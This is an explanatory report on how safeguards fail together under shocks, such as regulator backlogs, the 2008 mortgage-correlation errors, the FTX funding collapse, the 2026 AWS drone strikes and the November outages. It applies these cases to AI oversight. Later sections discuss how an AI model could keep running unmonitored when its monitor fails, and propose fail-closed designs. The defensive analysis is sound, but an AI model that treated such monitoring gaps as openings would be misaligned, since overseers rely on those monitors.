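The closest parallel at a government agency comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The SEC must review each listed company's regular reports at least once every three years. It also reviews share offerings and mergers, which arrive in unpredictable waves. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2019), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that during these waves the SEC's letters about other companies' regular reports got worse, even though the agency had not lost staff.

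A busy agency can set priorities. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* looks at the yearly rush caused by more than 70% of companies ending their financial year in December. The SEC sends fewer letters when it is busy but concentrates on the worst cases. It copes with this rush better than with a sudden wave of mergers, perhaps because the rush comes at the same time every year. External shocks are more like the mergers, since they also tend to come without warning.

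An overloaded regulator that prioritizes its cases can still neglect some of the most important ones. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021), Samuel Bonsall, Eric Holzman and Brian Miller discuss companies that had to correct their accounts while the local SEC office had many open cases. A backlog one standard deviation above average made an investigation 10.4% less likely, and made an investigation 19.4% less likely to end in enforcement. The SEC still pursued cases in which executives had sold a lot of shares, but it opened fewer of those with the largest investor losses, which take longer to investigate.

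Bonsall and colleagues found that private lawsuits, a possible backup for a busy regulator, declined too. Shareholders were less likely to sue when the SEC had not acted, so a backlog at the SEC weakened both layers. Outside evaluators of AI systems could have the same problem if they depend on a regulator to get access or publish findings.

### Did fewer inspections cause harm?

Nobody has shown that the two agencies' missed inspections during the pandemic caused harm. The Labor Department's auditors wrote of "increased risk" and later "heightened risk", but they didn't estimate how many workers fell ill because an inspector stayed away. GAO describes an outbreak of infections from contaminated eye drops, which caused deaths and loss of vision. The FDA began investigating it in December 2022 and then found serious faults at the factory. Inspections are meant to catch such faults, but GAO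 doesn't attribute the outbreak to the inspection backlog.

One study does claim that weaker enforcement during the pandemic caused harm. In March 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxed enforcement of routine pollution monitoring and reporting. *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, by Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson, found that pollution then rose by 11.8% in counties with more industrial sites relative to those with fewer, and linked this to 53% more Covid-19 cases. An earlier version estimated 39% more cases, and the EPA's head rejected it, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. The rise in pollution is easier to believe than its link to cases, because many other factors affected how the virus spread in 2020.

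Better evidence comes from a calmer period. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in Texas, Arkansas and three neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisors quit, and only two field agents made the move. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), savings banks in the region then shifted as much as five percentage points more of their assets into risky property investments than savings banks elsewhere. More of them failed, and their failures cost more. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not show this pattern. The extra risk-taking stopped after 1986, when the national board sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. The loss of supervisory capacity clearly did damage, and restoring supervision took an emergency team from outside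 the region.

Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, studied coal-fired power plants during the US government shutdown of 2018–19, when the EPA sent its inspectors home. The plants ran their soot controls less and emitted more particulates, 15 to 19% above average according to E&E News' *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*. Their emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably rise. Devices in the smokestacks measure those two gases continuously and send the data to the EPA automatically, so operators knew a violation would be on record when staff returned.

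This result is especially useful for AI oversight because the same shock hit both kinds of monitoring at the same plants, and only the kind that needed visits failed. An automatic record of a developer's training runs could deter a company from cutting corners while the regulator's offices were empty, if the company couldn't edit the record. It would be less useful against harm that happens before anyone reads it.

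However, more inspections don't always mean less harm. In a field experiment in India, a state regulator made randomly chosen factories more than twice as likely to be inspected for environmental violations, but those factories complied only marginally better with pollution limits. The extra inspections found many violations but no more of the extreme polluters. OSHA's 50% drop in inspections therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 50% drop in protection. The loss could be smaller if the agency mostly skipped visits that would have changed little, or larger if employers realized that inspectors weren't coming.

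## Market crashes: mortgage securities in 2008 and AI safety funding in 2022

Inspection agencies seldom record how likely their safeguards are to fail together. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies did record such an estimate for investments built on American mortgages. It was far too low, and the results are documented. A crash can also affect AI safety directly by cutting its funding, as happened on a small scale in 2022.

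### How pooling was meant to protect investors

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans, usually thousands. Banks divided most of these securities into slices called tranches. When borrowers stopped paying, investors in the lowest tranche lost money first. Investors in the top tranche lost money only if the losses used up every tranche below theirs.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the principle with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The holder of the senior claim on the pool loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, that happens 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it happens 10% of the time, so pooling doesn't reduce that investor's chance of a loss.

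Banks then repeated the process with lower tranches from many mortgage securities, pooling them and dividing the new pool into tranches too. The result was a type of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) describes how this turned securities rated BBB, close to the lowest grade that many funds may buy, into a product rated mostly AAA, the highest grade.

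### Where the correlation figure came from

To rate a CDO, an agency had to estimate how strongly the defaults in its pool were linked. The three main agencies used versions of a model called the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each security in the pool gets a score:

score = √ρ × (shared factor) + √(1 − ρ) × (factor of its own)

Both factors are random numbers from a standard bell curve, and a security defaults if its score falls below a cutoff that matches its assumed default rate. The shared factor represents the economy, and the correlation ρ determines how much the economy affects each score. Given the state of the economy, defaults are independent, as the layers were in the common-shock formula.

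Standard & Poor's set the correlation ρ at 0.3 for securities backed by the same kind of loan, and Moody's used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that at 0.5, CDOs made from BBB tranches would not have been profitable. Banks paid the agencies to rate their products, so the agencies had a motive to choose a low number. But MacKenzie points out that 0.3 looked cautious at the time. One estimate, from losses on pools of mortgages between 1995 and 2002, was only 0.06. House prices had kept rising in those years, even through a recession, so the data did not include a fall in prices, the event that mattered most.

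The agencies also counted the same protection twice. One group of analysts rated the mortgage securities and gave credit for spreading the loans across the country. A second group took those ratings, treated the securities like bonds from separate companies, and gave credit for diversification again. But the pools already covered the whole country, so combining them added little protection. They all still shared the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices.

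Around 2006, a few CDO specialists at one agency examined the mortgages underlying some CDOs out of curiosity and found a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote it up because those CDOs weren't their responsibility and their method was crude.

A rough calculation with the simple model shows how much the difference mattered. Standard & Poor's assumed that a BBB subprime security (one backed by loans to people with poor credit) had a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. The calculation uses a very large pool of these securities, with a top tranche that loses money once more than a quarter of them have defaulted. The chance of that loss is about 1 in 8,800 with ρ at 0.3 and about 1 in 190 with ρ at 0.8.

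### Predicted and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed in June 2006 with the rates at which American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had actually defaulted by July 2009.

| Rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Actual default rate | Actual as a multiple of assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 190 |
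| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 330 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

These figures are for the mortgage securities that went into CDOs, not for the CDOs themselves. They also don't measure correlation directly. The agency could have underestimated how often such securities default on average, or how strongly their defaults are linked, and data from a single crisis isn't enough to distinguish the two errors.

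The simple model suggests that correlation alone could explain a lot. If 0.488% was the right long-run average default rate for BBB securities, a crisis in which 56% of them default should happen about once in 2.7 million three-year periods with ρ at 0.3, but about once in 660 with ρ at 0.8, which is rare but imaginable. The average was probably wrong too, because lenders had been relaxing their standards for years.

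In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) identified 727 of the CDOs, worth $641 billion at issue, and estimated write-downs of $420 billion. Even the senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average, and the junior AAA tranches lost 80%. In early 2007, forecasters expected losses of 3% to 5% on subprime mortgages. At losses of about 8%, the BBB tranches were worthless, and so was every tranche of a CDO made of them, including the AAA tranches.

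### The first layer of pooling mostly held

AAA ratings were worthless on CDOs, but not on the mortgage securities from which CDOs were built. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. The subprime ones lost even less, 0.42%, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Pooling and tranching thus protected senior investors quite well the first time, but failed when banks applied them again to the leftover tranches to create CDOs.

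Standard & Poor's also used different methods for the two ratings. For an ordinary mortgage security, it asked whether the top tranche would survive default rates like those of the Great Depression, which doesn't require estimating a correlation. MacKenzie thinks the same method, applied to CDOs made from BBB tranches, would probably have ruled out large AAA tranches. The comparison is imperfect because the agency's CDO model also assumed higher default rates when testing for a AAA rating, but it is still decent evidence for planning around a specific bad scenario.

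The CDOs also weakened other safeguards. Investors who bought BBB tranches had traditionally examined the loans and sometimes demanded changes to the pool. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of those tranches, and their managers had fees to earn, so this check disappeared. MacKenzie considers it plausible, though unproven, that lending standards fell further as a result.

Insurance failed in the same crisis. Banks had bought protection on their CDOs from AIG, the world's largest insurer. AIG wrote down $33.2 billion on those contracts, which pushed it close to bankruptcy. It was supposed to be the banks' backup, but it was exposed to the same fall in house prices as they were.

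### One bad scenario for the whole bank

In early 2009, American regulators began testing banks against the same recession. Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, called it an unprecedented simultaneous review of the country's 19 largest bank holding companies. According to the Federal Reserve, regulators applied the same two scenarios, one expected and one worse, to each bank's loans, investments, trading and income.

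Such stress tests are now routine. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, and prices fall by 30% for houses, 39% for commercial property and 58% for shares. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion in total. Their main capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money with risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, well above the required minimum of 4.5%.

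In a stress test, regulators set the shared factor to a bad value and work out what would happen to everything at once. This avoids the problem that the rating agencies failed to solve, because regulators don't need to know how often a severe recession happens or what ρ is. An AI company could do the same by imagining one bad month, with a falling share price, absent staff and scarce computing power, and checking how each safeguard would perform.

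However, stress tests protect only against the scenarios that somebody chooses, and a good result has no value if the models are wrong. A test also does little unless it has consequences. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the banks' stress-test-based capital requirements until 2027 while it considers changes to its models, so the 2026 results didn't change how much capital the banks must hold.

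### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022, prices of technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November, ending one of the largest new sources of money for AI safety research, the FTX Future Fund. The fund had started in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By September 1 it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). Only part of this went to AI safety, since the fund also supported work on pandemics and other risks, and one $10 million grant went to a vaccine company.

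The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on November 10, 2022. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grant commitments. Researchers who had planned around that money had to find another donor or stop their work.

The effect on a grantee depended on what other income it had. ProPublica, a large nonprofit news organization, had a grant from another of Bankman-Fried's charities, and two remaining payments were on hold. Its leaders told staff they would continue the work with other resources, which a small research group funded by a single grant could not do.

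The obvious replacement was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding, but paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out how much more selective to be. Its funders' wealth was largely in technology shares, and the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell by almost two thirds during 2022. The main donor and its backup both had less to give that year.

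FTX's collapse involved both a market crash and fraud, of which a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried. Falling cryptocurrency prices exposed the shortfall in its accounts sooner than it might otherwise have come to light. Whether the cause was fraud or the crash made little difference to grantees, but the fraud makes the case weaker evidence of how donors with honest accounts would behave in a crash.

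### Did technology companies cut safety teams more than others?

The same downturn led technology companies to cut staff. They announced nearly 160,000 job cuts in 2022 and another 101,000 by mid-February 2023, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams* (2023). The cuts included hundreds of content moderation jobs at social media companies. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google also shrank their "responsible AI" teams, which try to make AI products safe and fair.

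Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* cites a Financial Times report that put the number of responsible AI staff laid off in the dozens. That is few next to 260,000 layoffs, but the teams were tiny to begin with, so the share of their staff who lost their jobs matters more than the number.

Two companies allow a rough comparison:

- **Microsoft** cut its entire ethics and society team, of fewer than ten people, while laying off 10,000 employees, or about 5% of its staff. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* notes that the company kept its separate Office of Responsible AI and said that its overall spending on such work was increasing.
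- **Twitter** cut its responsible AI team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company and began eliminating about three quarters of all jobs, according to an article on the site Prasashan. It also closed teams working on security, public policy and human rights, ABC 17 News' *‘It’s an especially bad time’* reported.

Companies often cut whole teams at a time, so a layoff of 5% of a company's staff can eliminate 100% of one team, which looks much worse. If Microsoft had picked teams at random, it would have cut one small team in 20, and reporters would have noticed the loss of an ethics team more than most. Twitter made cuts nearly everywhere. Neither case shows that companies singled out safety work, though safety work clearly had no special protection.

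Microsoft's cut probably did more damage than its size suggests. According to Fortune (2023), a former employee told Platformer that the remaining office wrote the company's AI rules, while the team that closed had helped product staff apply them. Microsoft replied that its product teams now had their own people responsible for this. If those people were less effective, fewer products would have followed the same rules.

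Most of these teams worked on fairness, abuse and product ethics rather than on keeping control of highly capable AI, so what happened to them is only indirect evidence of how a company today would treat the staff who investigate a monitor's alerts.

### How safety funding depends on the value of AI companies

By late 2026, a market crash would affect AI safety through AI companies as well as donors. Developers pay for their own safety training, monitoring and safety staff with money from customers and investors. A company that spends more than it earns can keep paying for these only while investors cover the difference. AI companies do not usually publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders can't calculate how much of it a fall in revenue would threaten.

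Important donors are also exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety research, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Such investments let donors give more as AI companies grow, but they also make the donors' money likely to shrink at the same time as the companies' own safety budgets.

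If share prices fell 58%, as in the Federal Reserve's stress scenario, a foundation that holds only shares and gives away a fixed percentage of its wealth each year would cut its grants by 58%. A foundation concentrated in AI shares would probably lose more in a crash that began with AI. Having several such donors adds little protection if their fortunes rise and fall together. By the formula used earlier for AI judges, five donors whose fortunes have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) provide about as much diversity as 1.2 independent ones.

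Foundations can reduce the effect of a crash by giving away a larger share of their wealth in bad years. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute make funding somewhat more diverse, since their budgets don't depend directly on share prices, though a recession also puts pressure on government spending.

### Would a crash also reduce the danger?

A crash could also reduce the demands on the safeguards, because companies with less money for chips and training would build fewer large models. Safety researchers would then have more time to catch up.

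How far the load must fall depends on how many safeguards the crash affects. If the chance that all safeguards fail together rises by a factor of k, expected harm stays the same when the load falls by

1 − 1/k

Suppose a system has four safeguards that fail independently during the crash. If the crash doubles the failure rate of one of them, k is 2, and halving the load compensates. If it doubles the failure rate of all four, k is 16, and the load has to fall by 94%. A loss of research grants looks more like the first case, while a company running out of money looks more like the second, since it might cut monitoring, staff and careful training together.

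The 2022 downturn is weak evidence that safety work can suffer while other AI work grows. Meta and Twitter stepped up their AI research while cutting staff, Fortune reported, and Mark Zuckerberg made AI central to Meta's efficiency drive. Safety teams thus shrank as their workload grew. But the slump affected the whole technology industry, and ChatGPT's release partway through made AI the one area where companies wanted to spend more. A crash caused by disappointment with AI would presumably reduce AI training much more.

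Safety might also suffer first because a company that raised money in advance can keep training for a while after a crash, whereas a researcher waiting for the next grant payment can't continue. Besides the Future Fund's grants, FTX had put about $500 million into Anthropic, which both develops advanced AI and researches its safety. Anthropic had already received that money when FTX went bankrupt, but the Future Fund's unpaid grants stopped. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

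Chips also outlast the companies that buy them. When telecoms companies went bankrupt in the early 2000s, their cables stayed in the ground, and others bought them cheaply. After an AI crash, a less careful developer could buy computing power at a discount.

The evidence slightly favors the view that a general downturn like the one in 2022 makes AI less safe. A crash centered on AI would probably reduce the danger in the first months, because there would be fewer training runs and most existing safeguards would still be running. The recovery looks riskier because new investment can restart training quickly, while safety teams take time to rebuild. The FDA, similarly, was still short of experienced inspectors years after travel resumed.

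## Cloud outages in 2026: drone strikes in March and a cluster of failures in November

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Two of the data centers were supposed to back each other up. A market crash can take away the money for computing power, but it doesn't damage data centers. In November, computer systems at seven large organizations failed within a week, apparently for unrelated reasons.

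### What availability zones protect against

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. Zones don't share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS designs them so that a power cut, fire, flood, tornado or earthquake shouldn't disable two at once. It also updates the software in different zones at different times, in case an update is faulty.

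The zones in a region are up to 60 miles (about 100 kilometers) apart. A greater distance would protect them better, but customers often want identical copies of their data in two zones, which requires every change to reach both within a few milliseconds.

AWS's list of hazards does not include attacks. Its data centers have guards, fences and cameras, but *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that these are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles.

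Before the war, an AWS outage in October 2025 took down all three zones of one region, according to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers. The outage involved software and did no physical damage.

### Two zones in 17 hours

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects struck a data center in one of the three zones of AWS's United Arab Emirates region and started a fire, according to AWS status updates reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). Firefighters shut off the building's power and its backup generators, which is a normal response to a fire, so the generators couldn't supply power even though they hadn't broken down.

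For the next 17 hours, the design mostly worked. Amazon's main storage service, S3, ran normally, and AWS reported that customers who had spread their applications across zones were unaffected. Some networking functions returned errors, and extra demand in the two remaining zones slowed the launch of new machines there. AWS advised customers to use those zones or another region.

The next morning a second zone lost power. S3 can survive the loss of one zone, but with two badly damaged, many attempts to save or retrieve data failed. A major database service also failed, along with many services that relied on it. Machines already running in the third zone kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones anywhere in the region. The console and command-line tools that customers use to control their machines also stopped working properly while AWS was urging people to move their data out.

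AWS first described each outage as a "localized power issue". It confirmed the drone strikes about a day and a half after its first notice. By then it had also found structural damage and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. A customer who had followed the early advice and moved to the second zone would have lost service twice in two days.

In Bahrain, a drone landed near another AWS data center and knocked out one zone of that region.

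### Repairs and backups

AWS initially expected the first zone to be back within hours. After the second zone failed, it estimated at least a day. By April 30 the estimate was several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirates zone. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* quotes AWS's statement that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." AWS was still working on the other two Emirates zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

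Customers in other regions were largely unaffected. Chan describes the disruption as localized and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that caused trouble worldwide. Copies in other regions also helped customers in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM reports that the ride-hailing company Careem and the payments firms Alaan and Hubpay were running again within days, as services moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM, a news site, had to restore some of its own missing data by hand from local systems. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said in September that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions.

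Some customers could not legally do this. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country. These rules protect data from foreign access, but here they also kept every copy within range of the drone strikes.

### Why the zones weren't independent under attack

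A fire in one data center barely raises the chance of a fire in another 60 miles away, but an attacker may choose both targets for the same reason. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas. If so, Iran chose the data centers because Amazon owned them, and separate power substations could not protect against that. AWS declined to comment on Iran's stated motive. But even if Iran had just hit the largest data centers it could find, both zones would have been in range.

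Nobody could have predicted the March drone strikes from past failure rates. They are believed to be the first air strikes to deliberately target data centers, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The records used to judge the reliability of zones contained no such event, just as the mortgage data from 1995 to 2002 contained no fall in house prices.

A hypothetical example shows how much a rare war can matter. If ordinary faults independently take each of three zones offline on one day in 1,000, two or more zones are down together on about one day in 330,000, or once in 900 years. If a war every 50 years also disables two zones for six months, that rises to about 1% of days, more than 3,000 times as often.

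Most of that increase comes from slow repairs. If the war disabled the zones for only a day, they would be down together about 20 times as often as with ordinary faults alone. Slow repairs also give an attacker time to hit a second zone before the first is running again, as probably happened in Bahrain.

### A monitor hosted beside its model

An AI company has to decide where to run the monitor that watches a model. If the monitor and the model are in the same data center, one strike can disable both, which is safe as long as the model stops when the monitor does.

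| What a strike disables | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model and its monitor | Safe, unless another copy of the model runs elsewhere without a monitor |
| The model only | Safe, because the monitor has nothing left to watch |
| The monitor only | Unsafe, unless the model stops automatically |
| The connection between them | The same as losing the monitor |

The load drops to zero at the moment the safeguard fails, so this is much less dangerous than several safeguards failing together while the thing they guard keeps running.

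The risk comes from partial overlap, which occurred in the Emirates region. Machines in the third zone kept running while CloudWatch, the AWS service that customers use to monitor their systems, was impaired. IsDown also lists problems with CloudTrail, which records who did what in an account, and GuardDuty, which looks for signs of intrusion. An AI model already running in the third zone could have kept running while its developer struggled to observe or control it. CloudWatch tracks measures such as error rates and doesn't judge an AI's behavior, but a monitor built to judge behavior could easily rely on the same storage and databases.

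Moving to another region creates a similar risk. A developer with many customers probably runs copies of its model in several regions. If one region fails, software can send users to the others within minutes. But if the monitor ran only in the lost region, the model would keep answering without it. Staff rebuilding the service by hand could also leave the model unmonitored by restoring it first, since customers are asking for it.

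A simple protection is to let the model produce output only while it receives a regular signal from a working monitor. The monitor would then fail closed, like OpenAI's Control Room. A spare monitor in another region would reduce interruptions, but a full-size one would double the computing power that monitoring needs.

The closest known link between the strikes and AI is the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, which Kahn reports. Kahn adds that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected military computing. A US Air Force contractor said that facilities inside the United States hold the more sensitive government workloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Press coverage does not establish whether any AI company had a monitor in the damaged zones or has disclosed that its monitors and models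 depend on the same facilities.

### Seven outages in seven days

The November 2026 failures had no visible attacker. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists the following failures.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
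| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications; flights grounded nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departures | A system outage, not explained further |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments and transfers | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A "technical issue" |
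| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance; the director of national intelligence blamed security patches |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) considers the absence of an attack the scary part.

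### Coincidence or common cause?

Independent failures sometimes cluster by chance. How surprising a cluster is depends on how many failures a normal week brings, which the Associated Press article doesn't say. If large organizations average one newsworthy outage a week, a given week has seven or more about once in 230 years. If the average is three, it happens nearly twice a year. (Both figures assume that outages arrive independently at a steady rate.)

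The count of seven also partly reflects press attention. After Microsoft's outage and the grounding of flights, reporters had a reason to cover failures they might otherwise have ignored. Trouble signing in to a hotel website would not normally be national news. Such a list is easy to extend, and the same article mentions a breach of a CIA system, which was a cyberattack and therefore a different kind of event.

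Tracing each failure back can show whether the failures shared a cause, which counting them cannot. In March, both Emirates zones lost power because of Iranian drones, and without the war neither would have failed that week. Traced only as far as the loss of power, the failures could have been two separate faults.

The November outages mostly had different causes. Microsoft's stemmed from a fix from the summer, and JPMorgan's from a bug in its own software. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, traced the NSA's outage to an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. He said that after patching, some systems did "not come back up" as expected. Microsoft had begun installing its fix months before that alert. A separate US government warning about a flaw in the programming language Java came out only on November 17, too late to explain the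 outages of the previous six days.

Coincidence is therefore the better explanation for the group as a whole, but it is not certain. The public explanations for United and Marriott are too vague to trace. The companies also know far more about their own systems than about each other's, so the lack of evidence for a link does not rule one out.

A single entry in the table can also hide a common-cause failure. One defect at Microsoft disrupted email, chat and an AI assistant at the same time. If an AI company's monitor sent alerts through Teams, with email as the backup, that defect could have cut off both.

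### The rush to patch

AI does provide an indirect link. AI tools helped find the PHP flaws, and a startup called Calif used AI to help find the Java one. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, thousands of organizations have to install a patch at around the same time. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP work led to some limited outages and delays. If several of those came from the same patches, they were common-cause failures, even though the seven larger outages probably weren't.

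An AI company might need to apply the same urgent patch to its monitor, the system that alerts staff and the system that halts the model. Installing it everywhere at once could break all three. Updating one zone at a time, as AWS does, would avoid this but leave some systems unpatched for longer. Those systems are easier targets once the patch is out, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers are using AI to do this.

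A company can avoid part of this dilemma by pausing the model while it patches the monitor, then checking that the monitor works before restarting. If customers use the model around the clock, the company would need a second monitor to take over during the patch.

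## War, a government shutdown and a dispute over AI limits: the United States in early 2026

The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers were part of a war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran. Two other shocks had already hit the US government. The Department of Homeland Security had run out of funding two weeks earlier, and its cyber defense agency had sent most of its staff home. The day before the war began, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude, which the military relied on.

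| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | A 43-day government shutdown; the Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop its limits on military use |
| February 14, 2026 | Funding for Homeland Security lapses |
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 27 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| February 28 | The war with Iran begins |
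| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| March 18 | Hackers linked to Iran claim an attack on the medical device company Stryker |
| March 26 | A court in San Francisco blocks the measures against Anthropic |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington leaves a second designation in force |
| April 10 | Homeland Security recalls its furloughed staff |
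| April 30 | Funding returns |

### Three shocks with separate causes

The war caused neither the shutdown nor the dispute. Democrats in Congress had refused to fund Homeland Security without changes to immigration enforcement, according to S&P Global (2026). The dispute with Anthropic grew out of contract talks that began in the fall of 2025. Preparations for war may have made the Pentagon less patient in February, but on January 9 Hegseth had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

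The overlap is also less surprising than it looks. In *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (McNeill, 2026), a collection of testimony from Homeland Security's agencies, the Coast Guard counts 85 days without funding out of the 176 since October 1. A war that started on a random day in that period would have had a 48% chance of coinciding with a lapse. In the worked example near the start, each shock was present only 5% of the time. When one is present nearly half the time, overlaps are common even if neither causes the other.

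### A cyber agency with a quarter of its staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps companies protect power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. It doesn't regulate AI models, but hackers who steal a model can run it without its developer's monitoring, so AI safety depends partly on ordinary cybersecurity.

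CISA was shrinking long before the shutdown. MeriTalk's *CISA loses workers as DHS shutdown drags on, acting director says* reports that the agency had 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 by March 2026. Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* links the losses to the Trump administration's efficiency drive.

On February 11, three days before funding lapsed, CISA's acting director told Congress that the agency planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees at work during the shutdown (*Oversight Hearing*, Gottumukkala, 2026). Those 888 were about 27% of its January 2025 workforce. Earlier cuts account for roughly 40% of the drop, and the shutdown accounts for the rest.

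During a funding lapse, CISA may do only what is essential to protect life and property. It kept its 24-hour operations center open, responded to imminent threats, shared information about new vulnerabilities and ran security services that other agencies use. It stopped strategic planning, writing new guidance and developing technical tools, and it delayed or scaled back security assessments, training and exercises. It also paused work on a rule that would require companies to report cyberattacks, and canceled all seven public meetings about it. The acting director said that most of CISA's work is prevention, which is hard to justify as a response to an imminent threat. Under this legal test, CISA therefore cuts prevention first, much as the FDA dropped routine inspections during the pandemic and kept the "mission critical" ones.

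Some evidence suggests that the essential work continued at full speed. CISA publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It testified that it had added 257 flaws under the Trump administration by February 11 and 292 by March 25. It therefore added nearly six a week between those dates, a period that includes the shutdown, compared with fewer than five a week before. The increase could simply reflect more attacks, but a team failing at this task would probably have added fewer flaws.

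Nick Andersen, who had since become acting director, gave Congress a gloomier picture on March 25. According to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*, he said the agency had furloughed about 60% of its workforce and had 1,000 vacancies. Six members of a team that hunts for intruders had resigned in one day. He called the remaining work necessary but "not sufficient to get ahead of the threat."

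The agency recovered in stages. On April 3, Trump ordered the department to find money to pay all its employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Directs Rest of DHS Staff to Be Paid* (2026). An April 10 notice obtained by CBS News recalled everyone on furlough. But on April 16, Andersen told lawmakers that the shutdown still ruled out many "preparatory activities" and much of the agency's normal outreach, as Nextgov's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026) reported. Funding returned on April 30, after 76 days.

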